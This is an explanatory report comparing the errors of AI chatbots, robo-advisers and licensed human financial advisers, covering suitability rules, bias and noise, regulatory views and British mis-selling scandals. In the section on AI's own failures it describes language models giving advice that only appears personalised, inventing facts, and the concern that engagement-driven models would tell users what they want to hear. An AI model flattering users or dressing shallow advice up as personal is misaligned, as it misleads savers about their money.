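# How AI Financial Advisers and Licensed Human Advisers Go Wrong: A Comparison of Their Errors

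## What suitable advice requires and how advice errors are described

Financial advice is a recommendation about what a particular person should do with their money, such as how much to save, which pension to choose, or whether to pay off a loan or invest instead. In countries with developed financial markets, people who give investment advice for a living generally need a regulator's permission. Over the past fifteen years or so, automated services have taken on part of this work, and since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 many people have also asked chatbots about money. Both people and machines give bad advice, and regulators and researchers want to know whether their errors differ, because checks designed to catch a salesperson's mistakes may miss those made by software. Comparing these errors requires a standard for good advice and terms for the ways advice can fall short of it.

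Suppose a woman of 60 plans to stop work in three years. She has £60,000 in savings and expects to spend £5,000 a year more than her pensions will pay, so her savings would cover the gap for twelve years if their value didn't change. When an adviser asks how she feels about risk, she calls herself adventurous. If the adviser relies on that answer and puts 90 per cent of the money into shares, and shares fall by 40 per cent just as she retires, she would lose £21,600 and the rest would last less than eight years. With 30 per cent in shares, she would lose £7,200 and the rest would last about ten and a half years.

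Her risk tolerance, the amount of risk she says she is willing to take, is high, and she may be describing her temperament accurately. But her risk capacity, the loss she can afford given her income, savings, debts and time horizon, is low. A 30-year-old with the same savings and temperament but a steady salary could wait decades for prices to recover, and would have the capacity she lacks. In its 2011 draft guidance, *Assessing suitability*, the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, tied capacity to the client's standard of living and said that advisers should take into account whether losing any capital would materially harm it.

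Suitability is the legal requirement that a recommendation fit the client's goals, circumstances, and willingness and ability to bear loss. British firms must follow *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)*, a chapter in the rulebook of the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A firm must learn the client's investment knowledge and experience, her finances (including her ability to bear losses) and her objectives (including her risk tolerance), and may recommend only what fits both her tolerance and her ability to bear losses. The portfolio with 90 per cent in shares is therefore unsuitable, even though it matches her answer. The firm must also take reasonable steps to check that the information she gives is reliable, and if nothing on offer suits her, it must recommend nothing. *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower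 advice on single money decisions* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the duty remains in the British rules for narrower, single-decision advice that take effect in June 2027.

American usage is looser. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, describes risk tolerance in its guidance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for greater potential returns. A broker who records one score for both can easily overlook a mismatch between them, which is the disagreement that matters most for the 60-year-old.

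A best-interest duty is stricter than suitability because it also governs the adviser's motives. Under *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a broker may not put the firm's interest or their own ahead of the customer's, and should consider the reasonable alternatives that the firm offers. FINRA notes that this regulation displaces the older suitability rule wherever it applies. For example, two funds might track the same share index, one charging 0.2 per cent a year and the other charging 1.2 per cent and paying the broker a commission. Either might suit the 60-year-old in a modest amount, but a broker who recommends the more expensive fund for the commission has put their own interest first. The broker need not be aware of the conflict, since the SEC defines a conflict of interest as an interest that might incline a broker "consciously or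 unconsciously" towards advice that is not disinterested. The two standards are less distinct in Britain, where the suitability chapter already requires firms to have procedures for assessing whether an equivalent investment would also suit the client, taking cost into account.

### Three kinds of adviser

A licensed adviser is someone a regulator has authorised to recommend investments or other financial products. What advisers gain from a recommendation depends on how they are paid. Some earn a commission, which the product's seller pays only if the client buys. Others charge a percentage of the money they manage, say 1 per cent a year. This removes the reason to prefer one fund over another but leaves a reason to keep the money invested. If a client withdraws £20,000 to pay off a mortgage, the adviser's income falls by £200 a year. Still others draw a salary and have sales targets. *Robo-Advisors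 Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes securities advisers who meet such targets by promoting shares that their own firm has agreed to sell.

A robo-adviser is a regulated service that uses fixed rules to turn a short questionnaire into a portfolio, and usually manages the portfolio afterwards. Feng and colleagues describe the usual sequence. The client answers questions about goals, time horizon and risk tolerance. The software then picks a mix of investments, typically by looking for the best expected return at a given level of risk. After prices move, it rebalances the portfolio by buying and selling to bring the mix back to its target. Many of these services charge a percentage of the assets. Few advise on anything besides investments, so a client who ought to be paying off a credit card may not be told to.

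The chatbots discussed here run on large language models, AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) distinguishes these advice-only systems from robo-advisers because a chatbot's user still makes the decision and carries it out. Some chatbots are general-purpose products, and others belong to banks or investment firms. General-purpose chatbots are unregulated in Britain, but a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the regulator's remit, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. A bank's assistant may also use older technology. Bank of America's Erica, which had nearly 50 million users by August 2025, gives predefined responses and does not use a language model.

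A licensed adviser has to ask the 60-year-old about her retirement date and savings. A robo-adviser's form will probably ask too, but its designers decided in advance how much the answers count for every client. With a general-purpose chatbot, much depends on what she thinks to type. Morga (2026) points out in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* that American certified planners, unlike AI tools, have a legal responsibility to give the most fitting advice.

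Many people still ask AI for financial advice, though estimates of how many vary widely with the sample and the question. In Kemp's 2026 Gallup report, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, 18 per cent of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools, and 32 per cent had used a professional adviser. In Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey of 5,026 UK consumers, 16 per cent used AI for personal finance, and 61 per cent of those users had it suggest what they should do. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports that 55 per cent of the Americans in a TD Bank survey had asked a language model for financial advice. But in Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments*, only 25 per cent had used AI for their finances at all, and 5 per cent had made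 a specific investment based on it.

### The error profile

An error profile describes an adviser better than an error rate alone because it covers the kinds of mistakes the adviser makes, their frequency, their direction and scatter, their size, their spread across clients, and how easy they are to detect.

Mistakes include recommending too much risk, choosing a needlessly expensive fund, misstating a tax rule, making a calculation error, and leaving out something the client needed to know, such as that her employer would match her pension contributions. Frequency is the share of recommendations that contain a mistake. It can be compared between two advisers only if the person counting looks for the same kinds of mistake in both advisers' recommendations.

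Direction and scatter correspond to bias and noise. Bias is error that leans one way on average, and noise is scatter between judgements that should agree. Suppose four clients are alike in every respect that matters, and that the right share of their savings to hold in shares is 40 per cent. One adviser tells all four to hold 55 per cent. Another tells two of them 25 per cent and the other two 55. The first adviser has a bias of 15 percentage points and no noise. The second is right on average and has noise (the standard deviation of the answers) of 15 points. For any set of such judgements,

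$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2,$$

which comes to 225 in both cases. The two advisers are equally inaccurate, yet the remedies differ: a uniform correction of 15 points would cure the biased adviser completely and do nothing for the noisy one. Noise also has a practical advantage for the investigator, who can see it without knowing the right answer. If identical clients get different advice, somebody has had worse advice than somebody else.

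The size of an error is the harm it does, usually measured in money. An error that looks small can do a lot of harm. Greubel and colleagues stress, for example, that fees compound. An investment of £10,000 growing at 5 per cent a year for thirty years becomes about £43,200, but an extra percentage point of annual charges cuts that by a quarter, to about £32,400.

Some advice errors affect one client at a time, while correlated errors tend to affect many at once because they share a cause, such as a fault in one program that advises all of those clients. In a bad month, correlated errors can do far more damage than the same number of unrelated ones. Errors also vary in how easy they are to detect. Anyone can quickly look up a misquoted pension allowance, but a portfolio that is too risky for its owner looks successful as long as the market rises.

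Two advisers can have the same error rate but make very different errors, as this invented example shows. Each adviser has 1,000 clients with £40,000 each, and gives bad advice to 50 of them. Adviser A sells 50 clients a fund that costs 0.75 percentage points a year more than an otherwise identical one. Adviser B is a program, and for one week a fault makes it record short time horizons as long and long ones as short. As a result, 25 clients who need their money soon hold 50 percentage points too much in shares, and 25 long-term savers hold 50 points too little.

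| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Needlessly expensive fund | Wrong level of risk |
| Frequency | 50 in 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 |
| Direction and scatter | Always towards the dearer fund | Half too risky, half too cautious |
| Size | £300 a year for each client | £8,000 for each of 25 clients if shares fall 40%; missed growth for the other 25 if shares rise |
| Spread across clients | One at a time, over several years | All in one week, from one cause |
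| Ease of detection | Visible to anyone who compares charges | Hidden, because each portfolio matches the horizon on file |

Adviser A's overcharging costs clients a total of £15,000 a year. Adviser B's 25 over-exposed clients could lose £200,000 in a single crash, more than thirteen years' worth of A's overcharging, or they could get lucky and come out ahead. A supervisor who pulls twenty of either adviser's files at random has a nearly two-in-three chance of drawing at least one bad case. The supervisor can recognise A's bad cases from the charges, but B's files look in order, so the supervisor would have to ring the client and ask when she plans to retire.

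### When there is no single right answer

These examples assume that somebody knows the right answer, and in personal finance that is seldom true. In the standard textbook model of portfolio choice, the share of savings to hold in equities is

$$\frac{\text{expected return on shares above the safe rate}}{\text{risk aversion} \times \text{variance of share returns}}.$$

If share returns have a standard deviation of 18 per cent a year, an expected extra return of 4 per cent and a risk-aversion score of 3 give a model portfolio with 41 per cent in shares. With an extra return of 5 per cent and a score of 2, the figure is 77 per cent, and with 3 per cent and a score of 5, it is 19 per cent. None of these inputs is unusual. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) makes the general point that reasonable advisers will disagree about a given client because the best portfolio depends on assumptions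 that are in dispute.

Investment results also can't settle whether advice was suitable. A cautious portfolio that misses a boom may have been good advice, so the SEC judges a broker's care as of the time of the recommendation, "not in hindsight". Researchers have found three ways to identify errors without agreement on the right advice.

One is to use dominated products, which leave the client worse off than an available alternative whatever happens in the market. Greubel and colleagues built an experiment on this idea. Two providers offer funds that follow the same index, and each charges a fixed fee $\beta$ on every purchase and a proportion $\alpha$ of the final value. A saver who puts in $x$ each period ends with

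$$(x-\beta)(1-\alpha)\times M,$$

where $M$ depends only on the market and is the same for both funds. Because $M$ cancels out of the comparison, the better fund is simply the one with the larger $(x-\beta)(1-\alpha)$. Say provider A charges £1 and 10 per cent, and provider B £5 and 4 per cent. Someone who saves £50 a month does better with A (44.1 against 43.2), someone who saves £100 does better with B (91.2 against 89.1), and the crossover is at £65. An adviser who sends the £100 saver to A has made a mistake, and the researcher needs no view of her appetite for risk to call it one. The price of this certainty is a narrow test. It catches a bad choice between two index funds and is no help on whether a 60-year-old with small savings should be in index funds to begin with.

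Consistency checks can reveal errors even when the right portfolio is unknown. A researcher gives an adviser the same case twice to see whether the advice stays the same, or changes one fact that should matter to see whether the advice changes. Ross and Lo ran a large version with 1,000 invented clients, varying age, income, savings and other traits almost independently so that they could estimate how much each trait affected a language model's recommendation. They argue that the right portfolio, whatever it is, should not depend almost entirely on one answer, yet most of the models they tested relied heavily on stated risk tolerance. They add that this fault is hard to find by reading individual recommendations, because each can look sensible. A good result on a consistency check is weaker evidence than a bad one, since an adviser can be consistently wrong, for example by putting every client's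 money into the same overpriced fund.

The remaining method compares advice with the output of an economic model. A life-cycle model calculates how much a household should save and how much risk it should take at each age, given its earnings, its expected retirement and its dislike of uncertainty. Under such models, young workers should usually hold more in shares than older ones, because decades of future wages cushion any loss. The 60-year-old has only three years of wages left. Greubel and colleagues cite work by Choukhmane and colleagues (2026) in which following a language model's advice could move households closer to several of these prescriptions, though the results depended on the questions people asked. Unlike the other two methods, this comparison can cover a whole financial plan and estimate the cost of each departure from the model's prescription. But it relies on all the model's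 assumptions, and an adviser who departs from the prescription may know something about the client that the model leaves out, such as a sick husband or a house she means to sell.

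## Four views of whether AI advice fails differently

Researchers, regulators and robo-advice firms have given four main answers to the question of whether software gives bad advice in the same ways as people. One is that software avoids the worst human failings. Regulators mostly hold the firm responsible for its advice, whatever tools it uses, and expect the same familiar failures from software as from people. Some researchers and officials think AI makes mistakes of its own, and others want people and AI to check each other's work. These views overlap, and a few people hold more than one.

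### Software removes the worst human failings

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, start from the faults that the research literature reports in human advisers, who are often expensive, can give poor advice, and sometimes have conflicts of interest or commit misconduct. They conclude that generative AI could "help overcome the costs, biases, and conflicts of interest" of the traditional service. A general-purpose chatbot earns no commission when a saver buys a fund, and it costs little to consult. They base their case partly on the result mentioned earlier, that a language model's advice mostly moved people towards textbook principles. But nobody optimised these models to improve household finances, and they raise the concern that a model built to keep its users engaged would tell people what they want to hear.

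The founders of the first robo-advisers made a similar case for much simpler software. According to Fisch, Laboure and Turner (2018), Wealthfront began as a mutual fund company that used human advisers, and its founders changed course when they saw that software could bring investment advice to more people at lower cost. Wealthfront and Betterment opened the robo-adviser market to the public in 2010.

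In a 2016 interview published by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, Betterment founder Jon Stein said that most people who came directly to his firm had been investing on their own through a broker, so their choice was "robo-advice versus no advice". Most people in Britain are in that position. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in consumer finance for the FCA's board, reports that only 9 per cent of consumers use traditional advice.

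A lot depends on this choice of comparison. In the textbook portfolio model introduced earlier, a client who holds the wrong share of her savings in equities is as badly off as if her return fell every year by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{risk aversion} \times \text{variance of share returns} \times (\text{share held} - \text{best share})^2.$$

The earlier inputs, including a standard deviation of 18 per cent and a risk-aversion score of 3, gave a best share of 41 per cent. A client who gets no advice and leaves everything in cash loses the equivalent of about 0.8 percentage points a year. A robo-adviser that misses the best share by 15 points costs her only 0.1 points a year, plus a fee of, say, 0.25 points. A human adviser who gets the share exactly right but charges 1 per cent a year leaves her slightly worse off than she was in cash, unless the adviser also helps with something else,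 such as tax or debt. Cheap, somewhat inaccurate advice can therefore be better than either expensive advice or none.

The loss grows with the square of the error, which limits the argument. If the software puts 91 per cent of her money into shares, she loses 1.2 points a year and would have done better without it. Stein's comparison therefore favours software only if its errors are modest for most clients. Someone like the 60-year-old in the last section could be an exception.

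In a reply to Stein, also published by the CFA Institute, the writer agreed that robo-advice should be compared with no advice, but objected that Stein had then compared Betterment with a careless, conflicted human adviser, a "straw man". The writer argued that competent advisers already used software to rebalance portfolios and reduce tax, and had for decades been "equally free of conflicts of interest". If that's right, much of the benefit comes from cheap funds and from paying advisers without commission, and a firm could have both while still employing human advisers.

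### Failures follow the firm

Financial regulators tend to focus on the firm and apply the same rules whatever tool it uses. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance for American brokers, describes FINRA's rules as "intended to be technologically neutral" and applies them to generative AI. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to early 2025, likewise said in *"Isaac Newton to AI" Remarks before the National Press Club* (2023) that the agency looks at "the outcomes, rather than the tool itself". In remarks reported by Fortune (2023), he said that an adviser who uses an algorithm has "that same duty of care".

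In Britain the FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI. It relies on existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that holds senior managers accountable for what their firms do. Mills, who drew on 140 written submissions, concluded that this framework "remains sound" and reported that no firm had argued for changing the accountability model.

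The reasoning is that people at the firm decide what the software does. They choose the list of products, write or buy the program, test it and profit from it. *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?*, a student note in the Columbia Law Review, makes a more specific version of this argument. It rejects the popular claim that robo-advisers can't exercise enough care to meet the legal standard for American investment advisers, and argues that regulators should concentrate on loyalty, because "algorithms can be programmed to reflect a firm's existing conflicts of interest". Suppose a bank pays its advisers a bonus for selling the bank's own funds. If it replaces them with a program, it can tell the programmers to rank those funds first, and the client ends up in the same fund even though no adviser earns a bonus.

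Many rules against fraud apply only if somebody acted knowingly, recklessly or at least negligently. In *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, Gensler (2024) borrowed a classification of harms from the lawyers Robin Feldman and Kara Stein. Programmable harm occurs when someone sets up an algorithm to cheat people, which is ordinary fraud. Predictable harm occurs when someone deploys a model in reckless or knowing disregard of foreseeable risks. For instance, a firm might know that language models sometimes invent facts but let one recommend investments without testing it or checking its answers. Unpredictable harm covers the rest, and Gensler left some of it to the courts. He thought most cases would be programmable or predictable for the time being, so there would usually be a person to hold responsible. On this account, a broker whose model invents a reason to buy a bond has failed in much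 the same way as a broker who never supervised a reckless trainee.

The regulators assert that the same legal duties apply whether a person or a program gives the advice. That could be true even if a firm's software and staff don't go wrong in similar ways, as some would predict because both operate under the firm's incentives and controls. A ban on unsuitable recommendations covers both a salesman and a program, but it doesn't show a supervisor where to look for violations.

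Defenders of neutral rules also admit that AI strains those rules. Mills (2026), in *The FCA’s long term review into AI and retail financial services*, a speech he gave while preparing his review, said that the existing frameworks assumed occasional updates, predictable models and responsibility that lay clearly within the firm. AI challenges all of these assumptions, and harms "can scale in hours, not months". The CFA Institute's *Response to UK FCA Mills Review* supports keeping the existing frameworks but asks for practical guidance on how they apply as systems become more autonomous.

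There is a bigger gap when no regulated firm is involved. As Mills notes, a general-purpose chatbot may give a consumer highly personal recommendations even though the FCA doesn't regulate it. The approach works through the firm's duties, so it does much less for someone whose only adviser is a chatbot.

### AI fails in its own way

Ross and Lo see the danger in advice that seems to take account of the whole client but doesn't. They use the term "heuristic collapse" for a decision that should depend on many facts but in practice depends on one or two. They say this produces "the appearance of" personalised advice, and they regard current language models as "generators of plausible-sounding advice".

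A language model advising the 60-year-old who calls herself adventurous might mention her retirement date, her £60,000 and her pensions in a well-written explanation, and still choose her portfolio almost entirely from the word "adventurous". A human adviser who ignored her retirement date might well leave it out of the file, and a supervisor could notice that it was missing, whereas the model's explanation would include it. Ross and Lo therefore want auditors to run consistency checks like theirs as well as judge individual recommendations. They add that people overstate their appetite for risk when markets are rising and understate it after losses. An adviser that relies too heavily on what clients say about risk could push many of them into shares near the top of a boom.

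Gensler worried about many firms relying on the same model. He thought that the cost of data and computing, and the advantages of size, would leave the industry with a few dominant AI systems, on which thousands of financial firms would build their products. Each firm would then receive "the same signal from a base model or data aggregator", he said in the 2023 speech, and many would buy or sell together. In 2024 he asked his audience to imagine 8,316 institutions relying on one model, a number he took from the film *Her*, in which an AI companion is talking to that many other people. He called such monocultures "the classic problems that lead to systemic risk".

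Gensler's two positions are compatible. A firm may owe its clients the same duty whatever tool it uses, but firms could all sell at once even if each had carried out its duty reasonably. Existing guidance on managing the risks of models mainly addresses each firm separately, and Gensler said that even an updated version would be insufficient. Mills similarly warned that firms relying on the same models could produce "herding and a narrowing of consumer outcomes", and that supervisors who examine one firm at a time would not see the build-up.

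Ross and Lo's claim and Gensler's claim could each be true without the other. A model might fit every client's portfolio carefully and still advise millions of people to sell in the same week, while a small firm's model might use little of what clients tell it without affecting any market. But the two faults would reinforce each other, because if a client's answer to one question determines most of the portfolio, everyone who gives that answer will hold much the same investments.

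These problems may not be unique to AI. The advisers at a large bank may all work from one list of recommended funds, and human advisers use rules of thumb too. Gensler himself described AI's opacity, bias and inaccuracy as issues that "aren't new but are accentuated by it". A shared program can also be corrected for every client at once, whereas a bank that discovers a bad habit among its advisers has to retrain them one by one. Whether that advantage outweighs the danger of a shared fault depends on how quickly someone notices the fault.

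### Each can check the other

Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, gave the same fictional clients to 190 professional advisers and to language models, and concluded that both had faults. They want to combine the two in "AI draft and human override designs", in which the model writes the first recommendation and a professional decides whether to accept it.

Baeckström and Matkovskyy think that in a hybrid arrangement, the model's draft would "curb human noise" and the professional would still respond to the details of a client's situation, which they call cue-responsiveness. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), which summarises the published version of their study, calls this hybrid the most promising approach. Baeckström and Matkovskyy also describe current models as "cautious counsellors" rather than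 "money doctors". The second phrase comes from economists who argue that a trusted adviser helps clients by giving them the confidence to take worthwhile risks, much as a trusted doctor persuades patients to accept treatment.

The proposal depends on the two advisers making different mistakes, because a second opinion is worth little if it repeats the error in the first. It also depends on the reviewer's ability to tell good drafts from bad ones. Suppose that a share $e$ of the drafts contain a serious error, that the reviewer misses a share $m$ of those errors, and that the reviewer spoils a share $s$ of the sound drafts by overriding them wrongly. Then

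$$\text{final error rate} = e\,m + (1-e)\,s.$$

If 10 per cent of drafts are bad, and the reviewer misses a fifth of the bad ones and spoils 5 per cent of the good ones, the final error rate is 6.5 per cent, which is lower than without review. If the reviewer instead misses four-fifths of the bad drafts, the rate is 12.5 per cent, and clients would be better off with the unreviewed drafts.

Ross and Lo's argument bears on $m$. If the typical bad draft is fluent, mentions all the right facts and looks sensible on its own, a professional who reads one draft at a time will often miss the problem. The method should work better on errors that show up in a single file, such as a forgotten pension or a sum that doesn't add up. It may also help against human conflicts of interest, because a firm that keeps the drafts has a record when an adviser replaces a cheap fund with an expensive one.

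Baeckström told King's College London that whether AI can complement human advice is "an important future research area". Some in the industry are more sceptical, including Andy Rachleff, Wealthfront's co-founder, who has said that combining human advisers with automated investing hasn't worked.

### What each view predicts

No one quoted here addresses every aspect of the error profile, so some table entries extend an argument to points its supporters did not discuss.

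| | Software removes human failings | Failures follow the firm | AI fails in its own way | Each can check the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Rare, because software earns no commission | The firm's conflicts reappear in its software | A smaller problem than the model's own flaws | Human conflicts show up as changes to the draft |
| Fit to the client | Good enough to beat no advice, and often human advice | Depends on how well the firm tests and supervises | Sounds personal but depends on one or two facts | The model adds consistency and the adviser adds attention to detail |
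| Accuracy | High on textbook principles | Poor where the firm's controls are poor | Errors hide in fluent, confident answers | Each catches some of the other's mistakes |
| Shared errors | Limited, because the common approach is sound | Mostly confined to one firm's clients | Reach many clients, and sometimes many firms, at once | Fewer, if advisers really use the override |
| Detection | Easier, because software treats clients uniformly | Ordinary supervision works | Needs tests across many clients and firms | The reviewing professional finds them case by case |

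## Why licensed advisers mis-sell: commission or mistaken belief

Whether software could give better advice than people depends partly on why people give bad advice. Advisers may recommend poor products because the sellers pay them to, or because they sincerely think the products are good. If commission is the cause, a person or program that earns none should do better. Removing commission will change much less if the cause is mistaken belief. Economists have found evidence for both explanations, and some of the best evidence for each comes from the same group of Canadian advisers.

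Much of the public argument has been about mis-selling, which means selling a product by misdescribing it or to someone it does not suit. Britain has had several very large cases.

### Three British scandals

From 1988 British employees could leave their employer's pension scheme for a personal pension. Many employers' schemes promised an income based on salary and years of service, and the employer paid much of the cost. A personal pension was an individual investment account, usually with an insurance company, and the employer normally paid nothing into it. Salespeople earned commission only if the customer took out a personal pension. An employee on £12,000 a year whose employer contributed 10 per cent of pay gave up £1,200 a year by leaving, and took on sales charges and the risk of poor returns. The personal pension would have needed exceptional returns to make up the difference. In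 1994 regulators ordered firms to review these sales. The review ran into the next decade, and firms paid more than £10 billion in compensation to over a million people. *Financial services mis-selling* (2016), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, lists personal pensions among the prominent past cases of mass mis-selling.

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments if they fall ill or lose their job. Banks and other lenders sold it in large volumes alongside loans and credit cards between about 1990 and 2009. Many buyers, such as self-employed people whose policies covered only redundancy, could never have made a successful claim. The National Audit Office found that firms and their sales staff had strong financial incentives to sell PPI even to customers it did not suit. It concluded that many firms seem to have judged that the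 immediate profits would exceed any compensation and fines they might pay later.

PPI mis-selling took a long time to come to light. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received 1.49 million complaints about PPI between 2001 and January 2016, 93 per cent of them from 2010 onwards, after the mass selling had stopped. Between April 2011 and November 2015 firms paid £22.2 billion to more than 12 million customers, roughly £1,800 each, and they kept paying for several more years. The National Audit Office estimated that claims management companies, which pursue compensation for a fee, received between £3.8 billion and £5 billion of the £22.2 billion.

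The British Steel case involved far fewer people, but investigators read the advisers' files and could describe in detail what went wrong. British Steel's pension scheme promised its roughly 130,000 members a guaranteed income for life. In 2017 its sponsor, Tata Steel UK, was in financial difficulty and won approval to separate from the scheme. Members could join a replacement with lower future increases, or stay in the old scheme and pass into the Pension Protection Fund, a national safety net that typically pays somewhat less than the original scheme. About 44,000 members who had stopped building up benefits but had not begun to draw them could instead exchange the guaranteed income for a lump sum in a personal investment pension. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022), 7,834 people did so and took £2.8 billion with them. In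 the previous ten years an average of 166 members a year had transferred out.

The law required anyone giving up a pension worth more than £30,000 to consult a regulated adviser first, and the FCA's guidance told advisers to assume that a transfer would usually be unsuitable. But most advisers earned nothing unless the member transferred. An adviser who charged 2 per cent, for example, would earn £7,300 when a steelworker transferred a pension of the average value, £365,000. This was not strictly a commission, because the client paid it rather than a product's seller, but it gave advisers the same incentive to recommend a transfer. The FCA estimates that 79 per cent of the members who took advice transferred.

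When the FCA reviewed 192 of these transfers, it judged 47 per cent of the recommendations unsuitable and 21 per cent suitable. The other 32 per cent of files held too little information to judge. One steelworker, whom the National Audit Office calls John, had worked for the company for 38 years and had a pension worth £600,000. His adviser offered him rugby tickets and a night away if he agreed to transfer, did not ask about his finances, family or retirement plans, and guaranteed that the new pension would not lose money. John signed after two twenty-minute meetings. By 2020 the pension had lost £80,000. The adviser may have sincerely thought that transfers were a good idea, but could hardly have believed that money invested in financial markets could not lose value.

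The FCA blamed the problem partly on pay and partly on the rush. Firms with little experience of transfers suddenly had many worried clients, and some used a standard formula to save time. Members often wanted to leave. They distrusted Tata, had heard rumours that the Pension Protection Fund was a poor outcome, and had only a few months to decide. Some advisers gave this wish more weight than the income the member would need in retirement, which is much the same mistake as putting the 60-year-old into shares because she calls herself adventurous.

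Regulators noticed this case within months, far sooner than they acted on PPI, but they still responded late. The FCA first heard concerns in the summer of 2017. Its routine data did not include the number of pension transfers, and only five of the roughly 369 firms involved were large enough to have regular contact with it. In December 2017 the scheme's trustees, with the FCA's help, wrote to about 12,000 members who had asked for a transfer quotation. They said that leaving would not be the best course for most people and warned about investment scams, but did not mention that a regulated adviser's recommendation might be unsuitable. Members had completed 2,054 transfers by January 2018, and nearly three-quarters of the eventual total went through after that.

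At first the FCA relied on members to complain, and most didn't. Some told its researchers that they didn't know whether their advice had been bad, or felt awkward about complaining to their adviser. In 2022 the FCA confirmed a scheme that obliged firms to review their own advice, and firms had to make the last offers by February 2024, more than six years after the advice. The FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024) puts the compensation offered at more than £100 million, to at least 1,870 people. The FCA estimates that another 1,744 received unsuitable advice but were owed nothing, mainly because the cost of buying a guaranteed income had fallen since they left, so counting compensation payments understates the number of errors.

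How well the compensation repaired the damage is disputed. The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who investigates complaints against Britain's financial regulators, found that it had not returned the steelworkers to the position they would have been in had they stayed in the old scheme. The Commissioner also argued that the FCA had already known of the risks from conflicts of interest and gaps in advisers' expertise, and that earlier and more effective action could reasonably have reduced the harm. The FCA (2026) rejects the finding that it was slow to act, and says any assessment should consider what it knew at the time.

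### Worst cases and ordinary advice

Scandals show the worst cases rather than the average error rate, because a mistake becomes a scandal when it reaches many people and costs them a lot. The FCA found 47 per cent of the British Steel recommendations unsuitable, but only 17 per cent in a sample of 377 pension transfers from the whole market. The National Audit Office puts the figure at about 4 per cent for other kinds of advice. Judging all advisers by those the steelworkers met would overestimate the general rate of unsuitable advice about twelvefold.

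None of these rates is exact. Another 28 per cent of the files in the market-wide sample contained too little information to judge, so the true rate of unsuitable pension transfers there could be anywhere from 17 to 45 per cent. The rates also depend on who reviews the files. When firms reviewed their own British Steel files for the compensation scheme, they rated 49 per cent of the advice suitable, more than double the share that the FCA's reviewers had been able to rate suitable. An adviser who puts a client into a sound but needlessly expensive fund may well pass a suitability review.

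Until October 2020 advisers anywhere in Britain could make their fee for a pension transfer depend on its going ahead, so commission of this kind cannot by itself explain the gap between 47 per cent for the steelworkers' advisers and 17 per cent for the rest. Frightened clients and hurried firms must account for much of the difference. An adviser who can resist such a fee with a well-informed client and plenty of time may find it much harder when the client has already made up his mind.

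American records cover far more advisers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) collected the employment and disciplinary histories of everyone registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. The register has 23 categories of disclosure, some of which imply no wrongdoing. They counted six as misconduct, including criminal offences, regulatory offences and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour. Seven per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and the median settlement with a customer was $40,000.

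Like the British figures, this one needs careful reading. It is the share of advisers with misconduct anywhere on their record, whereas only about 1 per cent commit new misconduct in a given year. It also doesn't directly measure the share of recommendations that were bad. An adviser with one upheld complaint may have given sound advice to hundreds of other clients, and an adviser whose clients never notice they are overpaying keeps a clean record.

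The records are most informative about who offends. Egan and colleagues conclude that misconduct is too concentrated for random mistakes to explain. About a third of advisers with records are repeat offenders according to their abstract, or about a quarter according to their introduction. An adviser with a record is five times as likely to offend as the average adviser, even compared with colleagues at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time. Misconduct also varies by firm, with records held by more than 15 per cent of advisers at some of the largest firms but only about 3 per cent at USAA Financial Advisors. Advisers whose firm's executives had records were more than twice as likely to offend.

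Dismissal only partly solves the problem. Almost half of advisers who commit misconduct leave their firm within a year, but 44 per cent of those who lose their jobs find another in the industry within a year, typically at a firm that employs more people with misconduct records. These firms tend to serve ordinary savers, and misconduct is more common in areas with older and less educated residents. After the British Steel case, firms that had given steelworkers unsuitable advice also tried to return to the advice market. The FCA received twelve applications and refused them all.

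Neither commission nor mistaken belief explains this pattern very well. Many American advisers earn money from sales and never acquire a record, and the researchers found the same pattern among advisers who have the stricter fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first. Advisers who sincerely believe in expensive funds would seldom have a record, since selling an expensive but suitable fund usually breaks no rule. The repeat offenders look more like a dishonest minority whom some employers tolerate. Most clients will never meet one of them, so the error that matters to ordinary savers is the poor but legal recommendation.

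### What trained customers heard

Researchers can observe what advisers ordinarily recommend by sending trained people to pose as customers. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, did this with life insurance agents in two Indian cities. They chose life insurance because they could show that one common type of policy was a bad buy for almost anyone with access to a savings account.

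Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole-life and endowment policies add a savings plan, and an endowment pays a lump sum if the customer is still alive at the end. The researchers priced a popular endowment for a 35-year-old man who wanted 500,000 rupees of cover, then about $10,000. He would pay 25,186 rupees a year for sixteen years and be covered for twenty-five. He could instead buy a 25-year term policy with the same cover for 2,767 rupees a year and put the remaining 22,419 rupees into government savings certificates that paid 8 per cent. If he died at any point, his family would receive more from the term policy and the savings together. If he survived, the savings alone would be worth 50 per cent more than the endowment.

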